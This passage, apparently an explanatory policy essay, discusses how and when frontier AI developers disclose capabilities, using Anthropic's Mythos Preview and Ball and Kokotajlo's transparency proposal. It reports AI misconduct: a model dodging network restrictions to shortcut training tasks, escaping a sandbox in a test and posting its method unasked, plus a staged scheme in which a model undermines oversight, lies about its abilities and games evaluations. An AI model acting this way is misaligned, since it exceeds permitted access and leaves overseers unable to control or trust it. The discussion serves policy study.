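# Public disclosure of what future AI systems will be able to do

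## What outsiders can and cannot see before an AI system is released

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, use and test each new model for weeks or months before they sell it. During that time they know what the model can do and have some idea of what its successor will do. Public disclosure of future AI capabilities means sharing part of that knowledge early, so that governments, software maintainers and others the model will affect have time to prepare. Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, two AI policy researchers, published a framework for such disclosure in October 2024.

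A capability is something a model can do under stated conditions, such as finding a security flaw in a web browser within a few hours. A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. Its result is a minimum, since the model might do better with more time or better tools. An internal model is one that a developer's staff can use but the public cannot. The internal-public gap is the difference, in ability or in time, between a developer's best internal model and its best public one. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) instead count any model as internal if it does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, even if customers can use it too.

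Several developers also publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and how they will respond. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, provides for tests both during development and before release. It also sets in advance the levels of ability, called capability thresholds, at which the company must act. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI's models reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking in August 2026.

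### One model from plan to release

Anthropic gave an unusually detailed account of the months before the release of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Most of what outsiders know about that period comes from the *System Card* (2026), a technical report the company published on April 7.

A developer that plans a training run knows how much computing power it will spend, which new methods it will use and when it hopes to finish. It can also estimate the result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, urges developers to forecast a model's capabilities before they train it, and points to research on scaling laws, the regular relations between the resources that go into a model and its performance. The public normally sees none of this. Charnock and colleagues count early news of a training run among the things a company may reasonably want to keep from competitors. When Anthropic's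 chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a training delay in November 2026, the news made a headline: *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reported that the company had moved the start of its next model's main training phase from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify in Mythos Preview to advances by human researchers. It gave outside reviewers some further detail about these advances but told the public almost nothing, because it considers them sensitive.

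During training, developers test saved snapshots of the unfinished model, but normally nothing from this stage reaches the public. Early results suggested to Anthropic that Mythos Preview would have very strong general capabilities. Before the model was finished, the company also ran an automated review of several hundred thousand records of its behavior in training. The model had tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and had succeeded in about 0.01%, usually to download data that let it shortcut its task.

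Anthropic's staff could use earlier models as soon as a snapshot passed the tests done in training. This time the company held the model back for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments, including one that tested whether the model would try to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company. Staff received access on February 24. The review had missed the worst problems, and over the next weeks Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sealed-off computer and send a message to the researcher. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic concedes that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them. Staff also overrated the model at first,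 crediting it with several major research contributions that proved on inspection to be smaller or less independent. A report written on the first day of internal use would have understated the model's risks and overstated its research ability.

Outsiders usually cannot tell when a company has started using a new model internally. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal use generates none of the user reports, press coverage and independent tests that a public product does. Regulators therefore cannot find out on their own which internal models exist or what they can do. Staff may also use a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, so the internal version can do more than the public one even when the underlying model is the same. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, mentions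 two glimpses the public has had of unreleased models: an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an unreleased version of Claude, and unreleased models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The public learns less from such events than it would from a list of test results.

Before release, Anthropic gave METR, the research group Epoch AI and other testers, including government organizations, access to Mythos Preview on terms that Anthropic set. These testers learned what the model could do before the public did. In one external assessment, it became the first model to work through a private simulated computer network from beginning to end, and it completed an attack that would take an expert more than ten hours on a mock corporate network. It failed on another network that imitated industrial control equipment.

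On April 7, six weeks after staff first received the model, Anthropic published more than 200 pages about it but gave access only to selected organizations that maintain important software, for defensive security work. More often, companies release a model and its report together, though Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* records that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety results, and OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1. Anthropic states that its decision to restrict access did not stem from the requirements of its safety framework, so outsiders could not have predicted it from the framework's thresholds.

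### Preview, forecast and extrapolation

For a web browser's maintainer in March 2026, the best evidence of how good AI would soon be at finding and exploiting software flaws was the test results of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that already existed inside Anthropic. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then made a formal test of the task, with 250 trials that started from 50 kinds of crash in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview built working attacks very reliably and could use four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, unreliably. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defenses, so the scores overstate what the model would achieve against a complete browser. Mythos Preview also found thousands of serious flaws in real software,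 including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI. Ninety-nine percent of the flaws were still unfixed when Anthropic announced the model.

A preview covers only what a developer has already built. For anything later, the maintainer would need the developer's own forecast. In 2025, Google wrote that Gemini could reach the company's threshold for cyber risk in the "next few months". In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Such forecasts deserve attention because the people who make them have seen unpublished results and future plans. But neither forecast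 came with a probability. Amodei made his in an essay that argues for slower development, and readers cannot tell how much of it rests on data.

Outsiders can still extrapolate from the scores of public models. Epoch AI measures progress with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. On that index, the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch can make this comparison because both groups are available for testing, whereas usually only the developer has the scores for an internal model.

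How far extrapolation would have missed on software flaws depends on the test. In CyberGym, a model gets a rough description of a known flaw in an open-source project and must reproduce it. Two earlier Claude models scored 0.65 and 0.67, and Mythos Preview scored 0.83, a large step but perhaps one that a bold forecaster would have thought possible. On the Firefox task, anyone who started from two successes in several hundred attempts would have guessed far too low. Anthropic also tracks the wider trend with its own version of Epoch's index. It estimates that its models improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the run-up to Mythos Preview as before, depending on where one places the break in the trend. The estimate is very uncertain and depends on the choice of benchmarks, but a straight line through the earlier models' scores would have fallen short, probably because of research advances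 that no outsider knew about.

### Why the gap matters more when models build models

Developers use their internal models before release, increasingly for AI research, so the gap between internal and public models does more than shorten the time outsiders have to prepare. Kwon and Casper call internal use "upstream" of public use because what a company does with its best model today decides which products will exist later, and when. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how the company was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and relied partly on internal data that outsiders had not seen before. By September, Amodei was writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helped to build the next generation.

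AI's effect on the pace of progress had looked smaller in the spring. Technical staff at Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But the company estimated that overall progress sped up by less than twofold, because researchers must still test promising ideas in large experiments, which need computing power that faster staff cannot supply.

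When AI progress speeds up, outsiders miss more during a release delay of the same length. Patel (2026) makes this point in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, which argues that developers should have to release a model before they build on it. If progress doubles in speed, outsiders miss about as much change during six weeks of internal use as they previously did during twelve. Extrapolating from public models also becomes less reliable, because those models are further behind the internal ones.

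### Why developers release later, or release less

Some delay comes from testing and finishing a product. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before release, and that it finished its speech model Voice Engine in late 2022 but made it public only in early 2024. Little other evidence was available, because companies publish so little about internal use.

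The commercial case for holding a model longer rests on its value as a researcher. Stix and colleagues argue that AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable labor. A company that can automate their work may pull ahead of its competitors, but selling the model would give them the same tool. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* extends this argument to suggest that some important systems may never be released. Patel adds that a release takes effort away from the next model, because the developer has to build misuse filters and user interfaces, prepare secure versions for cloud partners, and train the model to make slides and animations that its own researchers do not need. But developers still earn their revenue by selling access, and Stix and colleagues noted in 2025 that competition was making releases more frequent. The argument for secrecy is strong only if a research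 lead is worth more than those sales, and developers may disagree on when that becomes true.

Law can also encourage developers to delay release. Many obligations begin when a company releases a system. Kwon and Casper found that a federal bill of 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would enforce its rules only against systems released externally, however dangerous an internal system might be. State laws in California and New York do address internal use, but leave key terms undefined. Governments can also restrict access directly, and a developer that expects such orders has another reason to wait. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reported that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, giving only undefined national security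 concerns as the reason.

Developers mostly cite safety as their reason for holding back, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because attackers could have used it to exploit flaws faster than anyone could repair them. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold because, it said, the risks of developing and testing models internally were also growing (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). Three months later Mills, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees reportedly no longer believed these models could be released safely, and some wanted to reserve future models for internal use.

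Keeping a model internal would remove some dangers but not others. METR explains that a thief can steal an unreleased model, an employee can misuse it, and the model itself may sabotage research. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills much the same: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Patel goes further and argues that the problems a developer must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before it can trust a model to build its successor. This seems right for monitoring, since monitors that cannot catch a model helping a customer with a weapon probably won't catch it tampering with the next model's training data. The argument fits misuse less well. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far but withheld it because of what strangers might do with it, and limiting access to a small, vetted staff reduces that danger a good deal.

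Much of the safety argument against disclosure concerns access to the model, and applies less to publishing what the model can do. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the market but published its test results. Some objections also apply to the information itself. Charnock and colleagues warn that news of a large shift of computing power toward internal use could lead competitors to speed up their own research. METR acknowledges that secrecy gives a model some protection, and compares responsible disclosure to the handling of newly found software flaws, which finders do not make public immediately.

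## The 2024 proposal to report new capabilities when they are first observed

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Ball had opposed the bill and Kokotajlo had supported it, but in October they set out what they agreed on in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), a short Foundation for American Innovation article that also ran in *Time*.

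Kokotajlo had been a governance researcher at OpenAI and, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, called for more transparency from AI companies when he left. In *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an interview with both men on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he had lost hope that OpenAI would handle human-level AI responsibly. Ball thought OpenAI was acting fairly responsibly for a company growing so fast. He wanted companies to govern themselves for the next few years because he doubted that anyone could yet write good rules for them, while Kokotajlo wanted government and the public to make more of the decisions.

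Ball and Kokotajlo's disagreement is a reason to take the proposal seriously, because measures they both accept don't depend on one view of regulation or of the companies' good faith. It also explains why none of the four measures gives anyone the power to approve, delay or stop a model. Ball expected better information to improve the behavior of companies that mostly govern themselves, while Kokotajlo expected it to make later, stricter rules better designed.

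### Why the public should know

Ball and Kokotajlo begin with the uncertainty about how much AI will matter over the next decade. Some forecasters expect it to matter about as much as the word processor, some compare it to the internet, and others expect systems that are generally more capable than people. Developers cannot resolve this uncertainty by inspecting their designs. They train neural networks instead of programming them and learn afterwards what the networks can do, so surprises are likely.

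A few companies will be the first to see any surprising new capabilities. The most advanced research increasingly happens inside these companies, which rarely publish it. The companies say that AI policy should come from democratic deliberation, but Ball and Kokotajlo reply that the public cannot deliberate about systems it has never heard of. An uninformed public might support harmful laws or fail to act when it should. In the worst case, only the companies and perhaps some senior officials would know that enormously powerful systems existed, which Ball and Kokotajlo consider incompatible with republican government. In the interview, both said they shared a worry about such a concentration of power.

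The last step in the argument is that transparency has fewer downsides than other kinds of regulation and can win wider support. The article gives little argument for this, and Ball told the interviewer that almost any rule is likely to worsen some part of the problem it addresses. For instance, a developer that must report what it finds has a reason to test less. But a mistaken disclosure rule probably does less harm than a mistaken rule about how to train models, which is reason enough for two opponents to start with disclosure.

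### What a developer would report

A developer would have to report when it first observes that a model has reached a "novel and major capability", as measured by the company's own safety plan (another name for a safety framework). Ball's example was Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which tie stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities. If Anthropic found that a model had moved from level 2 to level 3, it would inform the public and the government. This assumes that every developer has published a safety plan. In 2024, most had, but not all.

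The article proposes reporting a capability when it is first observed, whereas Ball spoke in the interview of a company that was "really convinced". Weeks can pass between first observing a capability and being convinced of it. Reporting immediately can spread early mistakes, such as when Anthropic's staff overrated Mythos Preview, but waiting for certainty leaves outsiders less time to prepare. Reporting could instead be triggered at other moments, such as the start of internal use.

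The developer would disclose that a model has the ability, but not how the company achieved it. Ball feared that publishing methods would give away intellectual property that matters for competition and national security. The disclosure would give the public a preview, but it would be little help to forecasters, who want to know the methods. Kokotajlo said that if he knew how OpenAI had trained its reasoning model o1, he could estimate what the same method would achieve with a hundred times more computing power.

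The US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, could pass on the news, in which case the developer could remain anonymous. Governments could require this by law, or companies could commit to it voluntarily. The proposal includes no deadline, format or request for test scores. A minimal report might reveal only that some developer has a model that can substantially help a novice build a biological weapon. A public health agency would also want to know how reliably the model does this, at what cost, and whether anyone has tried it outside a test.

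### Training goals, safety cases and whistleblowers

The second measure would have developers publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution. Capability reports do not cover this information. With it, users could tell a fault from an intended behavior, and outsiders could find problems in the principles. Kokotajlo's deeper concern was that everyone might come to rely on AI systems that follow instructions known only to a few people at the company.

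Developers would also publish safety cases for their models, including internal ones, explaining why they think each model will pursue its intended goals or at least will not cause a catastrophe. A company could redact trade secrets, and no regulator would have to approve the document. Other industries require much more from a safety case, and critics said the proposal used the term too loosely. Kokotajlo answered that a paragraph would have been enough for GPT-4, which was too weak to do the things people feared. He expected the public to ask harder questions as models improved, and safety cases to grow to many pages of experiments. He had often debated with colleagues in OpenAI's cafeteria whether a model might only pretend to share its developer's goals, and he wanted academics to be able to join in.

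The proposal includes no audits, so it relies on whistleblower protection for enforcement. An employee who saw the company break its published plan could tell the government privately without fear of a lawsuit. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, objected that a company could push out likely whistleblowers or let fewer people know what its models can do. Ball called the measure a bet that, of the perhaps 250 people who really matter at these companies, some are both honest and hard to replace. Kokotajlo agreed that the bet might fail. For capability reports, success also depends on how clear the threshold is, because an employee can hardly report a breach when nobody can say whether the model has passed the threshold.

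### Would a risk report be more informative?

Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* accepts the case for transparency but objects to focusing it on safety cases. Redwood, which studies the risks of advanced AI, wants developers to write risk reports that compile all the important evidence on present and near-term catastrophic risk, including safety incidents, broken commitments and dangers that the evidence cannot rule out. The reports would also include interviews with employees on topics including the capabilities they expect, which would give readers some of the forward-looking information that a safety case can leave out.

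Redwood's main argument is that researchers who must write a case for a model's safety will tend to look for reasons why it is safe. They are under more pressure to do so because the company would probably carry on even if they failed to make the case. Redwood expects the resulting safety cases to be poor, and considers the safety policies behind them too weak and vague for compliance to mean much.

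Redwood also sets out a counterargument about the burden of proof. Evidence will be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for more. If companies must argue for safety and cannot, the natural conclusion is that they should stop, but if they only have to compile evidence of danger, finding little can look like permission to go ahead. Redwood agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but doubts that a bad safety case would lead anyone to take strong action. It wants developers to admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety, and suggests that they include a safety case in the risk report, where others can criticize it.

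One reader replied that a new label would not make researchers more willing to write about extreme dangers. This may be right, and Redwood offers no experiment to test it. Redwood's proposal for outside reviewers, who would check what the company had redacted, request missing information and comment in public, probably matters more than the name. A participant in the forum discussion of *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* added that safety cases will tend to accompany releases, whereas a risk report can appear at any time. That advantage is smaller over Ball and Kokotajlo's version, which already covers internal models. Redwood still seems to have the better argument if the goal is to inform the public. A risk report must contain evidence like Anthropic's account of dozens of incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview, whereas a company arguing that its model is safe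 has every reason to leave such evidence out.

### Where the trigger fails

Many abilities improve gradually, so no single result counts as the first observation. Suppose a model completes a certain kind of cyberattack in 20% of attempts, a later snapshot in 35% and the next in 55%. A developer can set a reporting threshold in advance, say 50%, but then a model at 49% goes unreported, although an attacker who can try twice will usually succeed with it. The score also depends on how much time and computing power the testers allow. For an ability like this, the developer would do better to publish the whole series of results than to announce that a model has crossed that threshold.

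Vague thresholds also cause disputes over whether a developer has complied. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, California's SB 53 already required developers to follow their own published safety policies. Within a day, The Midas Project, an AI safety organization, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law. Ball described the dispute in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He took no side because he was advising a group drafting a report on how the law was working, but he observed that such policies inevitably contain ambiguities and that no trusted institution exists to resolve them.

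Under the 2024 proposal, the developer would write the threshold and also judge whether its model had passed it. A company with precise, low thresholds would file many reports and look more dangerous than a competitor with a loosely worded plan. Outsiders also struggle to write good thresholds. Redwood suggested that full risk reports might begin once AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, and a forum reader asked how anyone would measure that and whether companies would use the uncertainty to delay reporting.

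Anonymity would not last long. The article names four companies at the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta. A notice that a model had reached AI Safety Level 3 would identify Anthropic, because the scale is Anthropic's. The institute could rewrite each notice in neutral terms, but this would make it less clear what the model can do, and the developer's next release might reveal the source anyway. While it lasted, anonymity would hinder enforcement. Outsiders could not compare the notice with the company's plan, and an employee whose company had stayed silent might assume that the notice came from their employer.

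The most serious gap is that safety plans list dangers, while Ball and Kokotajlo wanted the public to learn about beneficial capabilities as well. A model that became very good at designing medicines would trigger a report only if that skill also counted as a threat. Even dangerous abilities may not trigger one. Anthropic's framework did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview, so a report tied to that framework might never have been due. The proposal's premise that surprises are likely weakens the case for this trigger, because a list written in advance will miss some of them. Developers could keep a second list of useful abilities, or report any result that greatly surprised their own staff.

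### The unit distance result

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed an ability of this useful kind by showing what a model had done with it. The unit distance problem, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős in 1946, asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs. Erdős found a rescaled grid that gives n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C, which grows only slightly faster than n because C/log log n shrinks toward zero. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. OpenAI's model disproved this by constructing, for infinitely many values of n, arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that δ can be 0.014.

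OpenAI published the proof, along with an abridged record of the model's reasoning and the success rates of its models on the problem with different amounts of computing power. It described the model as a new general-purpose one rather than one built for mathematics, but did not give its name, a release date or any results measured against a safety threshold. The public could not use the model, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

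An AI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture surprised people who follow the field closely. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) simplified the proof and recorded their reactions. Thomas Bloom had put the problem on a list of the top ten Erdős problems on April 16. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of them eventually, but not within a month. Timothy Gowers misunderstood the news at first and spent an evening believing that the model had proved the conjecture, which he thought might mean it would soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn the next morning that it had found a counterexample, because a proof seemed to need a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

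Gowers then asked how to judge an AI's mathematical ability from such a result. He suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. He guessed that the series for this proof was fairly short, since much of what the proof needed was already in the literature. The model may therefore have had an advantage on this style of problem without being better than mathematicians in general, though Gowers also bet that progress was not about to level off. A single result shows the best that a model has done but is weak evidence of its usual level. The success rates help in estimating that level. The model's results on the other Erdős problems in the same evaluation would have helped more, but OpenAI did not include them in the announcement.

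The result is easier to verify than a capability report that gives no evidence, because mathematicians can check the proof instead of having to trust the developer. But OpenAI chose which result to announce and when, and the news was flattering. A developer has much less reason to announce an alarming capability, and a reporting duty is meant to remove that choice. OpenAI also wrote that AI was about to take a serious role in the creative parts of research, especially AI research, but readers could not tell from a geometry proof how close the model had come to that.

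### What Ball and Kokotajlo have argued since

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) kept the aim of early warning but proposed shifting oversight from single models to whole companies, including their internal models. One reason was that developers now update models almost every week. Companies would volunteer for supervision by private bodies and receive protection from some lawsuits in return. Continuous oversight would also ease the problem of abilities that emerge gradually, since it does not have to wait for a model to cross a threshold.

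By February 2026 Ball considered disclosure insufficient without verification. In Hyperdimensional he compared the situation to a world where companies must publish their accounts but there are no auditors, and he called for independent private experts to check developers' claims. He had already supported outside checks in 2024, although the joint proposal did not mention them. When Labenz asked that year why outsiders should not inspect the training process, Kokotajlo was wholly in favor of inspection, and Ball wanted private evaluators to do it instead of the government.

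Ball announced in mid-2026 that he was joining OpenAI, so he now works for a company that a reporting duty would bind. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he said that he could no longer think clearly about frontier developers without working at one, and that companies will increasingly make their most important decisions before any release. He was also alarmed by a voluntary federal testing program. It was run mainly by intelligence agencies and its details were to be classified, so officials could use secret standards to test models that the public does not know exist. In 2024 he and Kokotajlo had imagined a government institute that would pass such knowledge on. That institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its future was uncertain when he spoke.

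Kokotajlo's later work goes much further than the 2024 article, which would have developers disclose a new capability but not the method behind it. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, part of the successor to his forecasting scenario AI 2027, recommends "total research transparency". Developers would publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments, and keep mainly the model weights and some training data secret. The plan also treats evaluation results as a poor substitute for using a model directly, which a capability report does not let people do. It assumes an agreement between the United States and China to limit AI development, so it is not a proposal for present conditions. It concedes that if companies had to publish every result, they might avoid research that could make them look bad.

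The idea appeals to people who do this work today because it would reverse who has to give reasons. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written just after its author had spent months running a process to inform the public about the risk of losing control of AI at several companies, complains that evaluators such as METR must justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish.

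## When a report should be due

Ball and Kokotajlo propose that developers report a capability when they first observe it, but the proposal sets no deadline. Other proposals would trigger the duty to report before training, at an early sign of the capability, when staff begin to use the model, on fixed dates, or at public release. An earlier report gives outsiders more time to prepare, but less of it is based on tests. If an event triggers the report, a developer can postpone the event, rush the report, or arrange for the event never to officially happen.

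### Before and during training

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to assess the risks of their models "as appropriate, before and during training". Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, lists what they could share before a training run begins, including the expected start and end dates, the amount of computing power, the kinds of data (biological sequences, for example), the location and security of the data center, and which teams will test the model and for how many weeks. The company would also state how capable it expects the model to be and whether the model will approach a risk threshold.

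Nobody can test a model at this point, so the notice is a forecast, but outsiders can check whether its parts are consistent. According to scaling laws, computing power, data and training time should be in rough proportion to each other and to the model's expected ability. If a company plans its largest run yet but expects hardly any improvement, a government can ask why. Afterwards, the government can compare the forecast with the test results and check whether the testers got the weeks they were promised. Belfield concedes that scaling laws are inexact and that training brings surprises. For instance, a figure for computing power would not have revealed the research advances behind Mythos Preview.

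The paperwork should take little work, because a company planning such an expensive run already has nearly all of this information. The commercial harm is more serious. Dates and computing power give competitors an idea of a company's costs and release plans, and they might move their own launches in response. Belfield would weigh each item separately and give the most sensitive ones only to governments.

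A developer could get around the rule by understating the ability it expects and later calling the result a surprise. It could also keep improving an existing model in steps, none of which counts as a new training run. For example, it could apply reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, to a model whose main training phase ended long ago. Mills names reinforcement learning as one of the techniques behind the recent rapid gains.

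The reporting period could instead start when a test finds one component of a dangerous ability. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) give the example of a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief must be able to pick locks, which takes skill with tools, which takes good hand-eye coordination. Pistillo and Stix, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, call such skills precursory capabilities because the final ability is impossible without them. Under their proposal, developers would agree on the precursors of each dangerous capability and sort them into zones by how close they are to a "red line". As soon as an internal test found a precursor, the developer would inform a government AI safety institute. The proposal does not cover disclosure to the public.

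Their worked example is scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. In the earliest zone, a model can reason about itself and achieve goals. Later it can reason about the people who oversee it, and then about the need to undermine their oversight. Next it can lie about its abilities, at first only when oversight is weak. In the last zone it can game evaluations without anyone noticing.

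Pistillo and Stix want such early notice because developers normally share results too late for anyone to act on them. OpenAI, for instance, published the system card for GPT-4o almost three months after releasing the model. Pistillo and Stix think even two weeks from the discovery of a dangerous capability, the period in the EU's AI Act, is too long.

Zones help with abilities that improve gradually, since outsiders get several reports along the way instead of one at an arbitrary score. But the earliest reports would mean little, because hand-eye coordination is useful for much besides burglary, and a model needs to reason about itself for plenty of harmless work. The last reports could be unreliable, because a model that can game evaluations can also game the test for that ability. The scheme also depends on skills arriving in a known order, but a model might reach the same result through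 skills that nobody has mapped. It would take a lot of work too, because developers would have to agree on a map for every danger and test for each skill on it throughout training. A developer that didn't want to report could test less or test badly.

### When staff start to use the model

A company knows when it gives its staff a new model, even if it has not tested the model well. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) would therefore count the deadline for a report from when a substantially more capable or riskier model enters internal use. Their guide, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out the decision in three steps.

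1. The developer asks whether the system poses a higher risk than anything it has released. It may do so because it is more capable, because it has fewer safeguards, or because its training makes hidden goals harder to rule out. A model that reasons in strings of numbers instead of human language is an example of the last kind. A bug fix or a single new tool does not count.
2. The developer asks whether its last safety case still holds. The case rests on the model's means, motive and opportunity to cause harm, and on those of any employee who might misuse it. If any of these has increased, the developer has 14 days to send the regulator an update. A serious incident that it did not foresee has the same effect.
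3. If neither has happened, the developer still reports every three months, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

The regulator gets a nearly complete report, and the public gets a summary without trade secrets or dangerous details. For Mythos Preview, the report would have been due by March 10, 2026, two weeks after staff received the model and four weeks before the public announcement. The company would not yet have known about every incident with early versions, but the regulator would have learned that the model existed and roughly what it could do.

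The developer decides whether a model is riskier and whether the old safety case still holds, and it has reasons to judge both in its own favor. It could give the model to a small team and call this testing. It could also run a series of short-lived versions, each only slightly better than the last, which is why Delaney and colleagues add the quarterly report. Charnock and colleagues would also require developers to report new uses of an internal model even when the safety case already covers them, such as when a model that has only written code starts to generate training data. They warn that such changes may be frequent, which would tempt companies to rush the reports or do them improperly.

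A report due fourteen days after internal use begins would come too late to prevent harm during those two weeks. A stricter rule could require the report before any staff use the model, but this would hold up the company's whole research program until the report was done and create heavy pressure to finish it. Developers would also oppose a duty to announce every unreleased model immediately, particularly if their competitors did not have to do the same.

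### On fixed dates

A fixed schedule leaves little room to argue about whether a report is due, and Charnock and colleagues think it is easier to enforce and verify. They think reports that follow significant changes are more informative but rely on companies to monitor themselves. They would combine the two by making a report due after any significant change or after 90 days, whichever comes first. They expect the burden to be highest at the start, when a developer has to list its internal models, and fairly low after that.

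Periodic reporting has already revealed a model that a release-based rule would have missed. In August 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's latest risk report described an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Staff used it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, but the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, so there are probably others. Reporting on time does not guarantee good information, though. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

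The main weakness of reporting on a schedule is that the information can be out of date. A model that enters internal use the day after a quarterly report can go unmentioned for three months, and a developer could time its internal releases to take advantage of this. Until the next report, outsiders have to judge the newer model by the results for an older one. This is reasonable while progress is slow and steady and a company's safeguards are stronger than its current models require, ideally strong enough for whatever it might train in the next six months. But if automating AI research makes progress much faster, no company can keep its safeguards that far ahead, and reports have to come more often.

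### Reports tied to a release

There are some good reasons to tie reports to releases. A developer knows most about a model when it releases it. Outside testers have often examined the model by then, and most companies already publish a system card at about that time. Adding a few requirements to an existing document is easier than creating a new process, which may prove impossible to establish. But a duty tied to releases also creates bad incentives.

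Companies release models in a hurry. Launches are complicated, competitors are preparing their own, and any task that can block a launch will get done on time, even if it is done badly. If a risk assessment can block the launch, safety researchers will have to drop more useful work to rush it out. Making the report due a month after the release, or at the end of the quarter, would avoid most of this pressure because the launch would not have to wait for it.

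A duty to report at release also comes too late if most of the danger lies in internal use. By then, staff have used the model for weeks or months, and somebody may already have stolen it. Tying safety duties to release also implies that a model is safe until then, and even people who know this is false may start to organize their work as if it were true.

A rule that makes reports due at release also doesn't clearly cover models that the company never releases. The lack of reports on these models would matter most to outsiders if internal models were far ahead of public ones, say by more than a year at the 2025 rate of progress, and if human engineers mostly managed teams of AI agents. Charnock and colleagues point out that even when a model is released, its system card may explain how an internal model helped to build it but leave out the other research that staff do with the internal model.

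A reporting duty that begins at release might also make companies release later. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 note from the AI Futures Project, argues that delay could widen the internal-public gap, because the company can keep using the model to build a better one. The note's two clearest cases of delay are Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview and US government restrictions on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which came from a reporting duty. Requiring a report that a company would mostly have written anyway would probably cause only a short delay, but requiring a model to pass difficult tests before release could cause a much longer one.

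Allowing delayed reports is one way to cover internal models without these problems. A developer would have to report on an internal model only if it was clearly more capable than the company's public ones, had passed some absolute level of ability, and had been in use for longer than a set period. The information could appear in the next quarterly report or a few months after that. This burdens the company less than an immediate notice would, because it has time to decide what it can safely publish and is less likely to give away an upcoming product. A duty that covers only a few important models should also meet less resistance. A delay of a few months is tolerable at an ordinary pace of progress, but it is too long if a model can help build its successor in that time.

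### One model under all five rules

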